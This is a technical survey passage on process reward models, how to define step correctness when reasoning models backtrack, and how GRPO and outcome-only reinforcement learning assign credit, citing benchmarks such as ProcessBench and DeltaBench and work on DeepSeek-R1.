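General models have probably improved since o1-mini, which dates from 2024. *OPV* (2025) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is about 92% accurate on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 89% on MATH and 81% on OlympiadBench, under the strictest of the paper's three criteria. *OPV*'s F1 scores combine precision and recall, so they can't be compared with ProcessBench's own.

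Finding errors is harder outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 PRMs and general models on 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Both kinds of model did much worse than on mathematics. PRMs tended to overlook more errors, while general models tended to report more errors that weren't there. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents that use tools such as web search. GPT-5.2-Thinking, at its medium setting, identified the first error 57.5% of the time.

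## Judging a step when the reasoning backtracks

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, notice a mistake, go back and try something else. For a PRM, this backtracking makes it harder to define where one step ends and the next begins, and what makes a step correct when a later one may withdraw it. DeepSeek cited both problems when it gave up on PRMs.

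### Where a step ends

Developers usually start a new step at every blank line. This works for short solutions, where a paragraph tends to contain one operation, but long traces have far more paragraphs. DeltaBench, the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,236 traces with a mean length of 4,418 tokens. Splitting them at blank lines gives an average of 157 steps, or about 28 tokens per step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems from 2024, which would come to about 310 steps at the same rate.

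A very short step may contain nothing to judge. It may be only "Wait, let me check that", which is neither true nor false, or a calculation whose conclusion comes in the next paragraph. More steps also give a PRM more chances to reject a sound trace by mistake.

He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 group the paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. The average trace has 16 sections. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model that writes the solutions. They removed the line breaks from about 2,000 long solutions, had a language model divide the text again by meaning, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result to mark the boundaries itself. Its solutions to MATH problems averaged 13 steps of about 410 tokens each.

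The drawback of larger steps is that one label covers more text. One problem in DeltaBench is to find the probability that lengths 1, x and y can form a triangle if x and y are random numbers between 0 and 3. In one section of the trace, the model correctly rewrites three inequalities, then claims that x + y > 1 always holds, which is false when x and y are both 0.3. The annotators marked the section as wrong and recorded separately which step contained the error. A PRM that outputs one score per section can't separate the three correct steps from the wrong one.

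The choice of step boundary may matter less when a PRM ranks finished solutions. Yang and colleagues had four PRMs choose among ten solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They split the solutions once at blank lines and once at words that signal reflection. Switching between the two methods changed the number of correct choices by at most one. The effect could be larger in a search, where the PRM compares candidates for a single short step.

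### Labels that assume no recovery

The human labels of 2022 and 2023 were designed for solutions that don't recover from an error. DeepMind counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop there, so neither set of labels shows whether the model recovered. This mattered little when language models seldom corrected themselves.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, explain the reasoning behind these labels. Once a solution contains an error, the later steps inherit it, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. They therefore label the whole solution up to step t. Let eₜ be 1 if steps 1 to t contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

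eₜ₊₁ ≥ eₜ for every t,

so a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong. With backtracking, however, a trace can contain an error in step 1 and still end with sound reasoning and the right answer.

### One trace under four definitions

Suppose a model has to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which is 3. It starts with the wrong factors and then corrects itself. The table labels each step under four possible definitions of correctness, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

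| Step | Valid inference | Error-free so far | Still recoverable | Claims now in force are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It factors as (x − 1)(x − 6) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. So the larger root is 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Check: 36 − 30 + 6 = 12, so the factors are wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Use (x − 2)(x − 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. The answer is 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

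Under "valid inference", a step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Step 2 passes because 6 would be the larger root if the factors in step 1 were right. This definition is the easiest to apply locally, since a checker needs only the step and the claims it relies on. But it rewards a model for building on its mistakes. Ten more valid deductions from the wrong factors would all have passed.

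The early human labels use the "error-free so far" definition, which gives this trace the same labels as one that never makes the check and answers 6. A policy trained only on such labels would gain nothing by correcting itself. A search that discards failed steps would also discard this trace at step 1. That does little harm if another candidate starts with the right factors, but on a hard problem almost every candidate may contain an error somewhere.

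Under the "still recoverable" standard, a step passes if the model can reach the right answer from that point, which is what a hard Monte Carlo label measures. Any competent model can recover from a wrong factorization, so all five steps pass and the labels don't show where the mistake is. Soft labels, which record the success rate, give some indication of where it is, but the drop in success rate after an error shrinks as models get better at correcting themselves. If the success rate is 97% before an error and 95% after it, a developer needs about 770 continuations from each point for the difference to be twice its standard error.

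Under the fourth definition, a step is correct if everything the model is still asserting after that step is true. In step 3, the model withdraws the wrong factors and, with them, the root of 6. This is the only one of the four definitions whose labels show both the mistake and the recovery.

How the developer combines the labels also affects what a policy would learn. A direct solution, "The factors are (x − 2)(x − 3), so the larger root is 3", has two steps that pass under every definition. If the reward is the sum of the labels, this solution scores 2. The backtracking trace scores 3 under the fourth definition and 4 under "valid inference", so the policy could increase its reward by making mistakes and then correcting them. Averaging the labels removes that incentive but creates an incentive to pad, because adding ten true but pointless restatements to the backtracking trace would raise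 its average under the fourth definition from 0.6 to 0.87.

### Guesses, suppositions and redundant checks

The first step would be harder to label if it began with "perhaps", because the model would be proposing the wrong factors without asserting them. Marking such steps correct lets a policy avoid penalties by hedging everything, but marking them incorrect discourages it from trying ideas that might not work, which it has to do on hard problems.

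A good label for a guess would reflect how promising it was when the model made it. Existing scorers are weak at related judgements, such as detecting strategy errors, where a model chooses an unsuitable method. On DeltaBench, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 score of 22 on these errors, compared with 36 on calculation errors.

Suppositions cause a different problem. A standard proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that √2 = p/q in lowest terms. It then deduces that p and q are both even, which contradicts the supposition. The opening claim is false and several later lines depend on it, yet the proof is sound. "Valid inference" still works here, but to apply the fourth definition, a labeller must read each line as a conditional, such as "if √2 = p/q, then p is even", and keep track of where the supposition ends.

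Some checks find no error. After step 5, the model might substitute 3 into the equation and get 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. This check is valid and true, and would remain so if the model repeated it five times. But it would be unfair to call the first one useless, because step 3 was the same kind of check and found an error. Whether a check was worth making depends on how likely a mistake seemed beforehand, not on its result.

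For DeltaBench, He et al. asked annotators whether each section of a reasoning trace was useful, meaning that it could help lead to the right answer. On average, 27% of the reasoning was not. Annotators agreed less about usefulness than about correctness. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people beyond chance, was 0.67 for usefulness and 0.74 for correctness. Cohen's kappa, the equivalent for two reviewers, was 0.61 and 0.84.

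### Finding errors in long traces

The traces in DeltaBench come from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning. Three annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked each trace, two reviewers checked their work, and five other people made spot checks.

The annotators agreed much more about errors than DeepMind's annotators did about whole solutions with correct answers, where Cohen's kappa was 0.34. But the two tasks differ, because He and colleagues first used automatic checks to select traces that probably had wrong results, and errors tend to be clearer in those. This selection also makes DeltaBench a better test of finding errors than of recognizing successful recoveries. He and colleagues report that 67.8% of the sampled traces contained no reflection that led to the right answer, but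 the share may be lower among traces not chosen for their errors.

The task is to find every wrong section, whereas ProcessBench requires finding only the first wrong step. For PRMs, He and colleagues counted a section as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the mean of all scores. They calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the results.

| Scorer | DeltaBench F1 | ProcessBench F1 |
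|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.8 | |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 29.2 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4 | |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 26.4 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 19.9 | 87.9 |
| Skywork's 7B PRM | 2.2 | |

OpenAI's o1-mini was far ahead on ProcessBench but came near the bottom here, although the two columns measure different things. He and colleagues found that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed to follow the critique instructions, while o1-preview tended to assume that a trace was correct. DeepSeek-R1 was also 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models, which is a problem for methods that use the policy as its own judge. These scorers all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

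The PRMs' results also depend heavily on the cut-off. When He and colleagues used the lowest 5% of all scores as the threshold, the result for Qwen's 7B PRM rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo. They consider this figure too generous because the threshold forces the PRM to reject a fixed share of sections. On a measure that needs no cut-off, the section that Qwen's 7B PRM scored lowest contained an error in 49% of the traces.

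The general models were worse at finding errors in longer traces, and their performance declined markedly between about 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. The PRMs were more stable, which He and colleagues attribute to the PRMs scoring one section at a time.

### Training a PRM to recognize corrections

Yang and colleagues compared two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made a mistake and later corrected it. Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-correcting ones. Skywork's PRM accepted 93% and 59%, and the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 79% and 27%.

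A PRM that applied "error-free so far" perfectly would reject every solution in the second set, so these drops don't necessarily mean that the PRMs failed to follow the reasoning. Qwen's small drop may be due to leniency. In a separate test on the steps of 800 solutions, it accepted 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of all the steps it accepted were wrong.

Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the error is also incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, sound approach. These rules are close to the fourth definition, but they don't clearly cover a step like step 3 of the quadratic trace, which withdraws the wrong factors without supplying the right ones.

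In their published example, the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Its solution has 11 steps, and in step 5 it calculates 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6. It then ranks the runners using the wrong speed in steps 6 and 7. In step 8 it says it will recheck the calculation, but it divides 2.5 by 4 and gets 0.625 again. It doesn't find the mistake and correct the ranking until step 9. Steps 1 to 4 are labelled correct, steps 5 to 8 incorrect, and steps 9 to 11 correct. A scorer can't simply reward steps that look like checks, because a check can repeat the error, as step 8 does.

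OpenAI's o1 produced the labels. People with university degrees then reviewed judgements from several models on the test solutions, and accepted a judgement only if both its label and its explanation were reasonable. They accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Seeing the models' explanations may have swayed the reviewers. These figures also don't measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

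A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 1.7 million of these samples had an F1 score of 0.83 on the steps of the 800 test solutions, compared with 0.77 for Qwen's PRM. Accepting every step could have scored as much as 0.76, so Qwen's PRM was hardly distinguishing good steps from bad. But the new PRM had an advantage, since the test labels followed the same rules as its training data.

The new PRM was also the best at choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, with 81.6% correct compared with 77.8% for the next best. This result is weaker evidence for the labelling rules than it appears, because Yang and colleagues were using the PRM partly as an ORM. They ranked solutions by the score of the last step alone, and they instructed o1 to label that step by whether its answer matched the reference answer.

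A better test of the new rules is to remove the labels they add. Yang and colleagues trained a second PRM on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first error. They trained a third on these truncated solutions plus enough new ones to restore the original number of labels.

| Training labels | MATH, best of 64 (%) | AIME 2024, best of 64 (of 30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.2 | 7 |
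| Up to the first error | 78.0 | 6 |
| Up to the first error, with added solutions | 79.2 | 5 |

Labels after the first error therefore seem to be about as useful as the same number of labels on new solutions. Labeling past the first error gets more useful training data from each solution, but the differences are too small to show that a PRM learns something from corrections that it can't learn from first errors. Choosing among finished solutions by their last step may also be a poor way to detect such a benefit.

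*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) combines scores for individual steps with a score for the whole trace. It is designed for models that write a long trace followed by a final response, and the paper reports gains in selecting training data, in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N. A score for the whole trace can give credit for a successful recovery even if some steps scored badly, but it doesn't determine what the step scores should mean.

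### Guiding reasoning models with an older PRM

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested what happens when a PRM built for ordinary solutions guides a reasoning model. At each step, the policy generated five candidates, each ending at a blank line, and the system kept the one that Qwen's PRM scored highest. They tried this with four standard mathematics models and three reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, on three benchmarks.

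Accuracy rose for the standard models, by more than 70% in relative terms in the best case. The reasoning models didn't improve, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 14% in relative terms. One of the standard models, DeepSeekMath-7B, had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the PRM didn't harm it. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the long thinking style causes the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

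To look for the cause inside the PRM, Dontsov and colleagues tried to predict its final score from its activity at each layer, using a linear formula fitted to 12,000 steps per policy. A neural network processes text in successive layers, and the early ones mostly contain simple features of the text. For steps from standard models, the early layers predicted almost none of the variation in the scores. For steps from reasoning models, the second layer already accounted for more than 60% of it. This suggests that the PRM was scoring those steps largely on surface features.

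Dontsov and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They found 50 features that were consistently more active on text from reasoning models. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical discussion, and the other 40 to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

This second finding is less conclusive than the first. The researchers had selected features that distinguish two kinds of text that are formatted differently, so we would expect some of the features to reflect formatting. These features could be active without changing the score. To test whether they change it, researchers would have to suppress them and see whether the PRM chose better steps.

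The reasoning traces in the experiment contained more backtracking than standard solutions, but their paragraphs were probably also shorter and less complete. Splitting steps at blank lines may have left the PRM comparing five fragments with little content, in which case even a perfect definition of correctness wouldn't have helped. Running the same test with larger steps would help separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of short steps.

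### Scoring the argument as it stands

Jia and colleagues sketch a more formal version of the fourth definition in an appendix. They represent the current state of the argument as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and arrows show which claims depend on which. The graph contains an error if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes it depends on. Most steps add nodes, while a step that backtracks deletes some.

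In the quadratic trace, step 1 adds the wrong factors and step 2 adds the root 6. Step 3 deletes both, and steps 4 and 5 add the right factors and the answer 3. Before scoring a step, the method would turn the current graph back into an ordinary solution without the deleted claims. At step 5, the PRM would therefore receive only the statements that the equation factors as (x − 2)(x − 3) and that the larger root is 3. This text contains no backtracking, so a PRM trained on solutions without backtracking could in principle score it.

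If f(Gₜ) is the predicted probability that the graph after step t contains an error, the change

f(Gₜ) − f(Gₜ₋₁)

shows what the step did. A perfect PRM would give changes of +1, 0, −1, 0 and 0 for the five steps. Step 1 introduces an error and step 3 removes it. The changes add up to zero, so a policy rewarded for reducing them couldn't profit from making a mistake and then repairing it.

The graph also catches some errors that checking only for truth would miss. In the baker problem, "18 − 3 = 15, so the bags bring in $15" ends with a true claim, but the claim doesn't follow from the subtraction, so the node fails.

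The proposal is conceptual, and Jia and colleagues did not test it on backtracking traces. Building the graph requires deciding which claims the model has withdrawn. This is easy when the model writes "so the factors are wrong", but harder when it drops an approach without comment and starts another. Suppositions don't fit the definition either, because the opening line of a proof by contradiction is a false node. The graph would have to store conditionals instead.

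### What each definition costs

The "error-free so far" standard is still workable for short solutions and for the clean write-up that many reasoning models produce after they finish thinking. It also takes less work to apply, because a labeller can stop at the first error. But if it is applied to the thinking itself, the model gets no credit for correcting an earlier error.

Judging whether a solution is "still recoverable" after a step requires only a checkable answer and a model to write continuations, but generating those continuations takes a lot of compute when traces are long. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours on A100 chips to label roughly a million steps with eight continuations each, or 83 seconds per step. These Monte Carlo labels also depended on which model wrote the continuations. Two models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps in 1,000 solutions, and they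 agreed less on longer solutions. On the same solutions, a PRM trained on o1's labels chose correctly for 78.6% of MATH problems, versus 76.0% for one trained on the Monte Carlo labels.

The "valid inference" standard suits proofs and suppositions, but a developer would also have to track which conclusions rest on a false claim. Otherwise, nearly every step in a long chain of deductions from one mistake would be judged correct.

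The fourth definition fits backtracking best, and Yang and colleagues' labels show that an approximation of it is workable in mathematics. The labeller has to follow the whole trace and keep track of which claims the model still relies on. DeltaBench's human annotation, which covers more than correctness, cost about $15 per trace. At that price, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would cost about $1.1 million. A language model is likely to be cheaper, but it has to be a strong one, because reviewers rejected about a third of GPT-4o's judgements even though its instructions included the reference answer.

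## How reinforcement learning works with outcome rewards alone

A developer who rewards only the final answer doesn't have to define what counts as a correct step. The policy attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a less resource-intensive variant of PPO, the algorithm used in the Math-Shepherd experiments.

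### From final answers to training updates

PPO normally trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the expected reward, which it compares with the actual reward. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO doesn't use a value model. It has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of those answers as the expected reward.

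The advantage of answer i, which measures how much better it did than expected, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. GRPO applies this one number to every token in the answer.

Suppose the policy attempts the baker problem four times and only the first attempt reaches $15. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, including those in correct lines.

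If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) When a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Outcome training therefore depends on problems that the policy solves sometimes but not always. Step scores have a clear potential advantage when every attempt fails, because they could still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

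Rare successes have a large effect. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of 3.87, while each failure has an advantage of −0.26.

For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and adjusts the policy to increase the result. It limits how much moving this ratio far from 1 can increase the result, so one batch of answers can't change the policy too much. It also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy.

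DeepSeek-AI (2025), in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ had its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1.0. At 1.0, PPO compares the actual final reward with the value model's prediction at each token. At lower values, it relies more on changes between successive predictions. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on its estimates of progress within a solution. DeepSeek argues that such estimates are especially hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written.

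### How a useful step earns credit

GRPO can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single answer. Over many answers, however, a step's average advantage depends on how often the answers that contain it succeed.

Suppose every attempt at the baker problem begins with the same two correct lines. Half of the attempts then divide correctly, and 80% of those reach $15. The other half divide incorrectly, and 10% of those recover and reach $15 anyway. The overall success rate is 45%, and in a large group the average advantages would be:

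| Part of the solution | Success rate of attempts containing it (%) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The first two lines | 45 | 0 |
| Correct division | 80 | +0.70 |
| Wrong division | 10 | −0.70 |

The penalties that the first two lines receive in failed attempts cancel the rewards they receive in successful ones. The policy becomes more likely to produce the correct division, even though nobody has labelled it as correct.

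Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the success rates in the table, but GRPO needs no extra continuations because it uses the attempts already generated for training. Those attempts come from the current policy, so the estimates don't become outdated as a fixed PRM's scores do.

The drawback is noise, because a harmless remark may happen to appear mostly in a group's successful attempts and get credit it doesn't deserve. Large effects like that of the division soon become clear, but long reasoning contains many choices with small effects, which are harder to detect. If a step raises the success rate only from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with the step and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

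### The process reward hidden in GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) turns this informal argument into an exact equivalence. It looks at answers in a group that begin with identical text. Suppose the first two of the four baker attempts, with rewards 1 and 0, share their opening line. GRPO gives that line an advantage of 1.73 in the first attempt and −0.58 in the second. Because the text is the same, the two updates push the same probabilities in opposite directions, and the average advantage is 0.58.

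A Monte Carlo PRM would score the shared line by the average reward of the attempts that begin with it, which is 0.5. Putting this score into the GRPO formula gives (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.433, which is also 0.58. Sullivan and Koller prove that the two calculations produce the same total update whenever the training loss weights every token equally and each batch of answers is used for only one update.

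They also checked how often answers overlap in practice by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six. In 99.8% of the groups, at least two answers shared an opening. This figure may overstate the importance of the hidden process reward, because two answers that share only their first word count as overlapping. The shared portion did grow considerably during training. But once an answer's text diverges from all the others in its group, its remaining tokens get the ordinary outcome advantage, even if another answer makes the same argument in different words.

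Like Monte Carlo labels, the hidden PRM's scores come entirely from final answers, so a nonsensical step that leads to the right answer still gets credit.

Sullivan and Koller use the equivalence to identify a possible flaw. In their example, three of six answers share an opening and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three answers each get 0.5. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it led to the best answer. Because three answers contain the opening, this effect is three times as strong as it would be if only one did. Avoiding the opening raises the current policy's average reward, but the policy may stop producing an opening that it could have learned to complete successfully.

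Their remedy divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. With two small models, this version beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, though some of the benchmarks contain only a few dozen problems. In one setting, standard GRPO lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 51.8% to 48.4%, while the modified version raised it to 55.8%.

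### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known demonstration of outcome training. DeepSeek applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek explains that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so imitating them could make the policy less likely to develop these habits. The rewards came from rules, such as the answer check.

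In the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its reasoning became longer during training, and the model began to reconsider and correct earlier steps, although training did not specifically reward this. Self-correction can become more common under an outcome reward because the model reaches the right answer more often when it corrects its mistakes.

The full DeepSeek-R1 model, which also went through supervised fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, did only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, at 79.8%. The difference was much larger on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench, where R1-Zero solved 17.1% and R1 solved 34.4%.

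R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have learned some reasoning from other models. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add such material, but that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model was also trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which helped it produce plausible attempts for GRPO to select from.

### The role of the starting model

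DeepSeek's supplement reports that its earlier attempts with smaller models "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME, a math competition. These were a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra text to reason better. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially, and DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training depends heavily on the capacity of the starting model.

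Another experiment in the same supplement shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for about 10,000 updates.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 18.1 |

DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The model's training data therefore couldn't have included o1's output. Its specialization in mathematics probably helped. The policy learns from a group of answers only if at least one is correct, and a model that can already solve some competition problems will produce correct answers more often than a general model of the same size.

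*DeepSeekMath* also reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. That model had already been trained on worked solutions, and these tests are easier than AIME, so the result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account of its failed runs.

A small model can do better by learning from a stronger model's answers than through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained to imitate solutions generated with DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6%. But someone must first train the stronger model, and DeepSeek expects further progress to still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

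### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from in theory?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much data a learner needs under process supervision and under outcome supervision. In the paper's setting, the learner has a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each with H steps. Every step has a reward, and an attempt's total reward is the sum of these. The learner sees the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

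Their method looks through a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, so any algorithm designed for process supervision can run on the data. For a policy π, the error in the predicted total reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n),

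where n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate functions and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data covers what π would do. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts do.

If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps, H, requires eight times as much data to keep the same bound. That increase is substantial, but it is polynomial in H, not exponential. This is what Jia, Rakhlin and Xie mean when they say that outcome supervision is statistically no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

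The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel. A function that overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3 still predicts the right total. But suppose attempts can reach the same halfway point by route A or B and leave it by route C or D. If the function overrates A and underrates C, it may predict the right total for A followed by C, but it will get the total wrong for A followed by D unless it underrates D equally. The errors can cancel for every combination only if the function overrates A and B by the same amount as it underrates C and D, and then they don't affect which route looks best.

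The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the attempts are independent samples from one policy. C must also be reasonably small, so the data has to include the actions that a better policy would take. The current situation must contain everything relevant to what happens next.

Language models meet the last condition, but in a way that doesn't help. Their situation is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation, and routes A and B can't be compared. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences between answers. They write that C essentially becomes a ratio for whole answers when each token is an action. The same reasoning seems to apply to their main theorem. If a new policy makes each of the 100 steps in an answer 10% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio is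 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about long chains of thought.

The theorem also leaves out the extra information that human labels can provide. It assumes that step rewards add up to the total reward. If the reward comes only from checking the final answer, every step before the last would have a true reward of zero. A human label can mark down bad reasoning in an attempt that reaches the right answer, and this information can't be recovered from the totals even with unlimited data.

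Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also analyse step rewards estimated from sampled continuations. They prove that a policy's advantage function, which measures how much each action improves the expected result, can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. Using the expected result itself as the reward can favour a worse policy. If a solution's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1, the improvements add up to 0.5, and the total would be the same if the rise took more steps. Adding up the chances themselves would reward extra steps that only keep the chance of success high.

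### When the learner collects its own data

In GRPO, the policy generates new attempts throughout training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, where the learner must also explore, and gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy from outcome rewards. The algorithm needs about H times as many attempts as a comparable one that uses step rewards, provided a single distribution of data could cover what all the candidate policies would do.

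Without that condition, learning from outcome feedback can take far more attempts. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems whose reward function has d unknown parameters. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² when each step is rewarded, but exponentially in d when only the total reward is given. They built these problems to prove that such cases exist, so the result doesn't show how common they are in mathematics or programming.

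They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely. An inaccurate reward model can keep the learner away from the attempts that would reveal the model's errors, so the learner may never find a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and the value of each action together. Like the theorem for recorded data, their results concern the number of attempts. The main algorithm requires a difficult optimization at every round, which would be impractical for a large language model.

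### Learning to judge steps without step labels

A policy trained on final answers may also become better at judging other solutions. *Is PRM Necessary?* tested this by prompting reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 score of 83.5 and QwQ-32B averaged 83.7, compared with 78.3 for the best trained PRM in the comparison, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model.

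The paper attributes the ability to judge steps to "pure RL", but DeepSeek-R1 also learned from supervised examples. Both reasoning models can also write out an analysis before giving a verdict, while the trained PRMs output scores directly. The comparison shows that a developer can get a good judge of steps without training a separate PRM, but not that outcome rewards alone produced the skill.

A cleaner experiment in the same paper tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model as it trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO. Its problem-solving accuracy and ProcessBench scores rose together. On GSM8K and MATH, the ProcessBench score rose sharply in the first 80 steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. Some of the early rise may have come from the model learning to follow instructions and give its verdict in the required format. Comparing the model with one trained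 only on the format would help separate this effect from improvement in judging solutions.

The paper also reports that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of the solutions to problems it had solved and 69% of the solutions to problems it had not. Part of this gap could reflect difficulty, since a hard problem is harder both to solve and to check.

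The models had more difficulty judging their own work. When QwQ-32B scored its own solutions to choose the best of 32, it reached 90.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 86.7% for majority voting, a difference of one problem out of 30. On one problem from a Chinese competition, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were correct. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, and 10 were correct. A model that accepts so many wrong solutions would be a poor source of rewards on the problems where a policy most needs guidance.

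### Does the reasoning itself improve?

Outcome training should improve reasoning as well as answers, because sound reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 30% of the time. If a fifth of a policy's attempts are sound, its overall success rate is 42%. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of +0.97 and unsound ones −0.24, so training favours sound reasoning even though the program checks only the answers.

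The pressure toward sound reasoning weakens when unsound reasoning succeeds nearly as often, as it might on a multiple-choice question with an easy shortcut. It disappears when every attempt in a group reaches the right answer, because all the advantages are zero. Training can therefore leave bad habits in place if they don't lower the policy's accuracy.

In a 2022 experiment, DeepMind found such habits in a policy trained on final answers, but it was much weaker than recent reasoning models, so the problem may be smaller now. The flawed ProcessBench solutions with correct answers show that checking answers misses many errors. They don't show that outcome training causes those errors, because the solutions came from models with various kinds of training.

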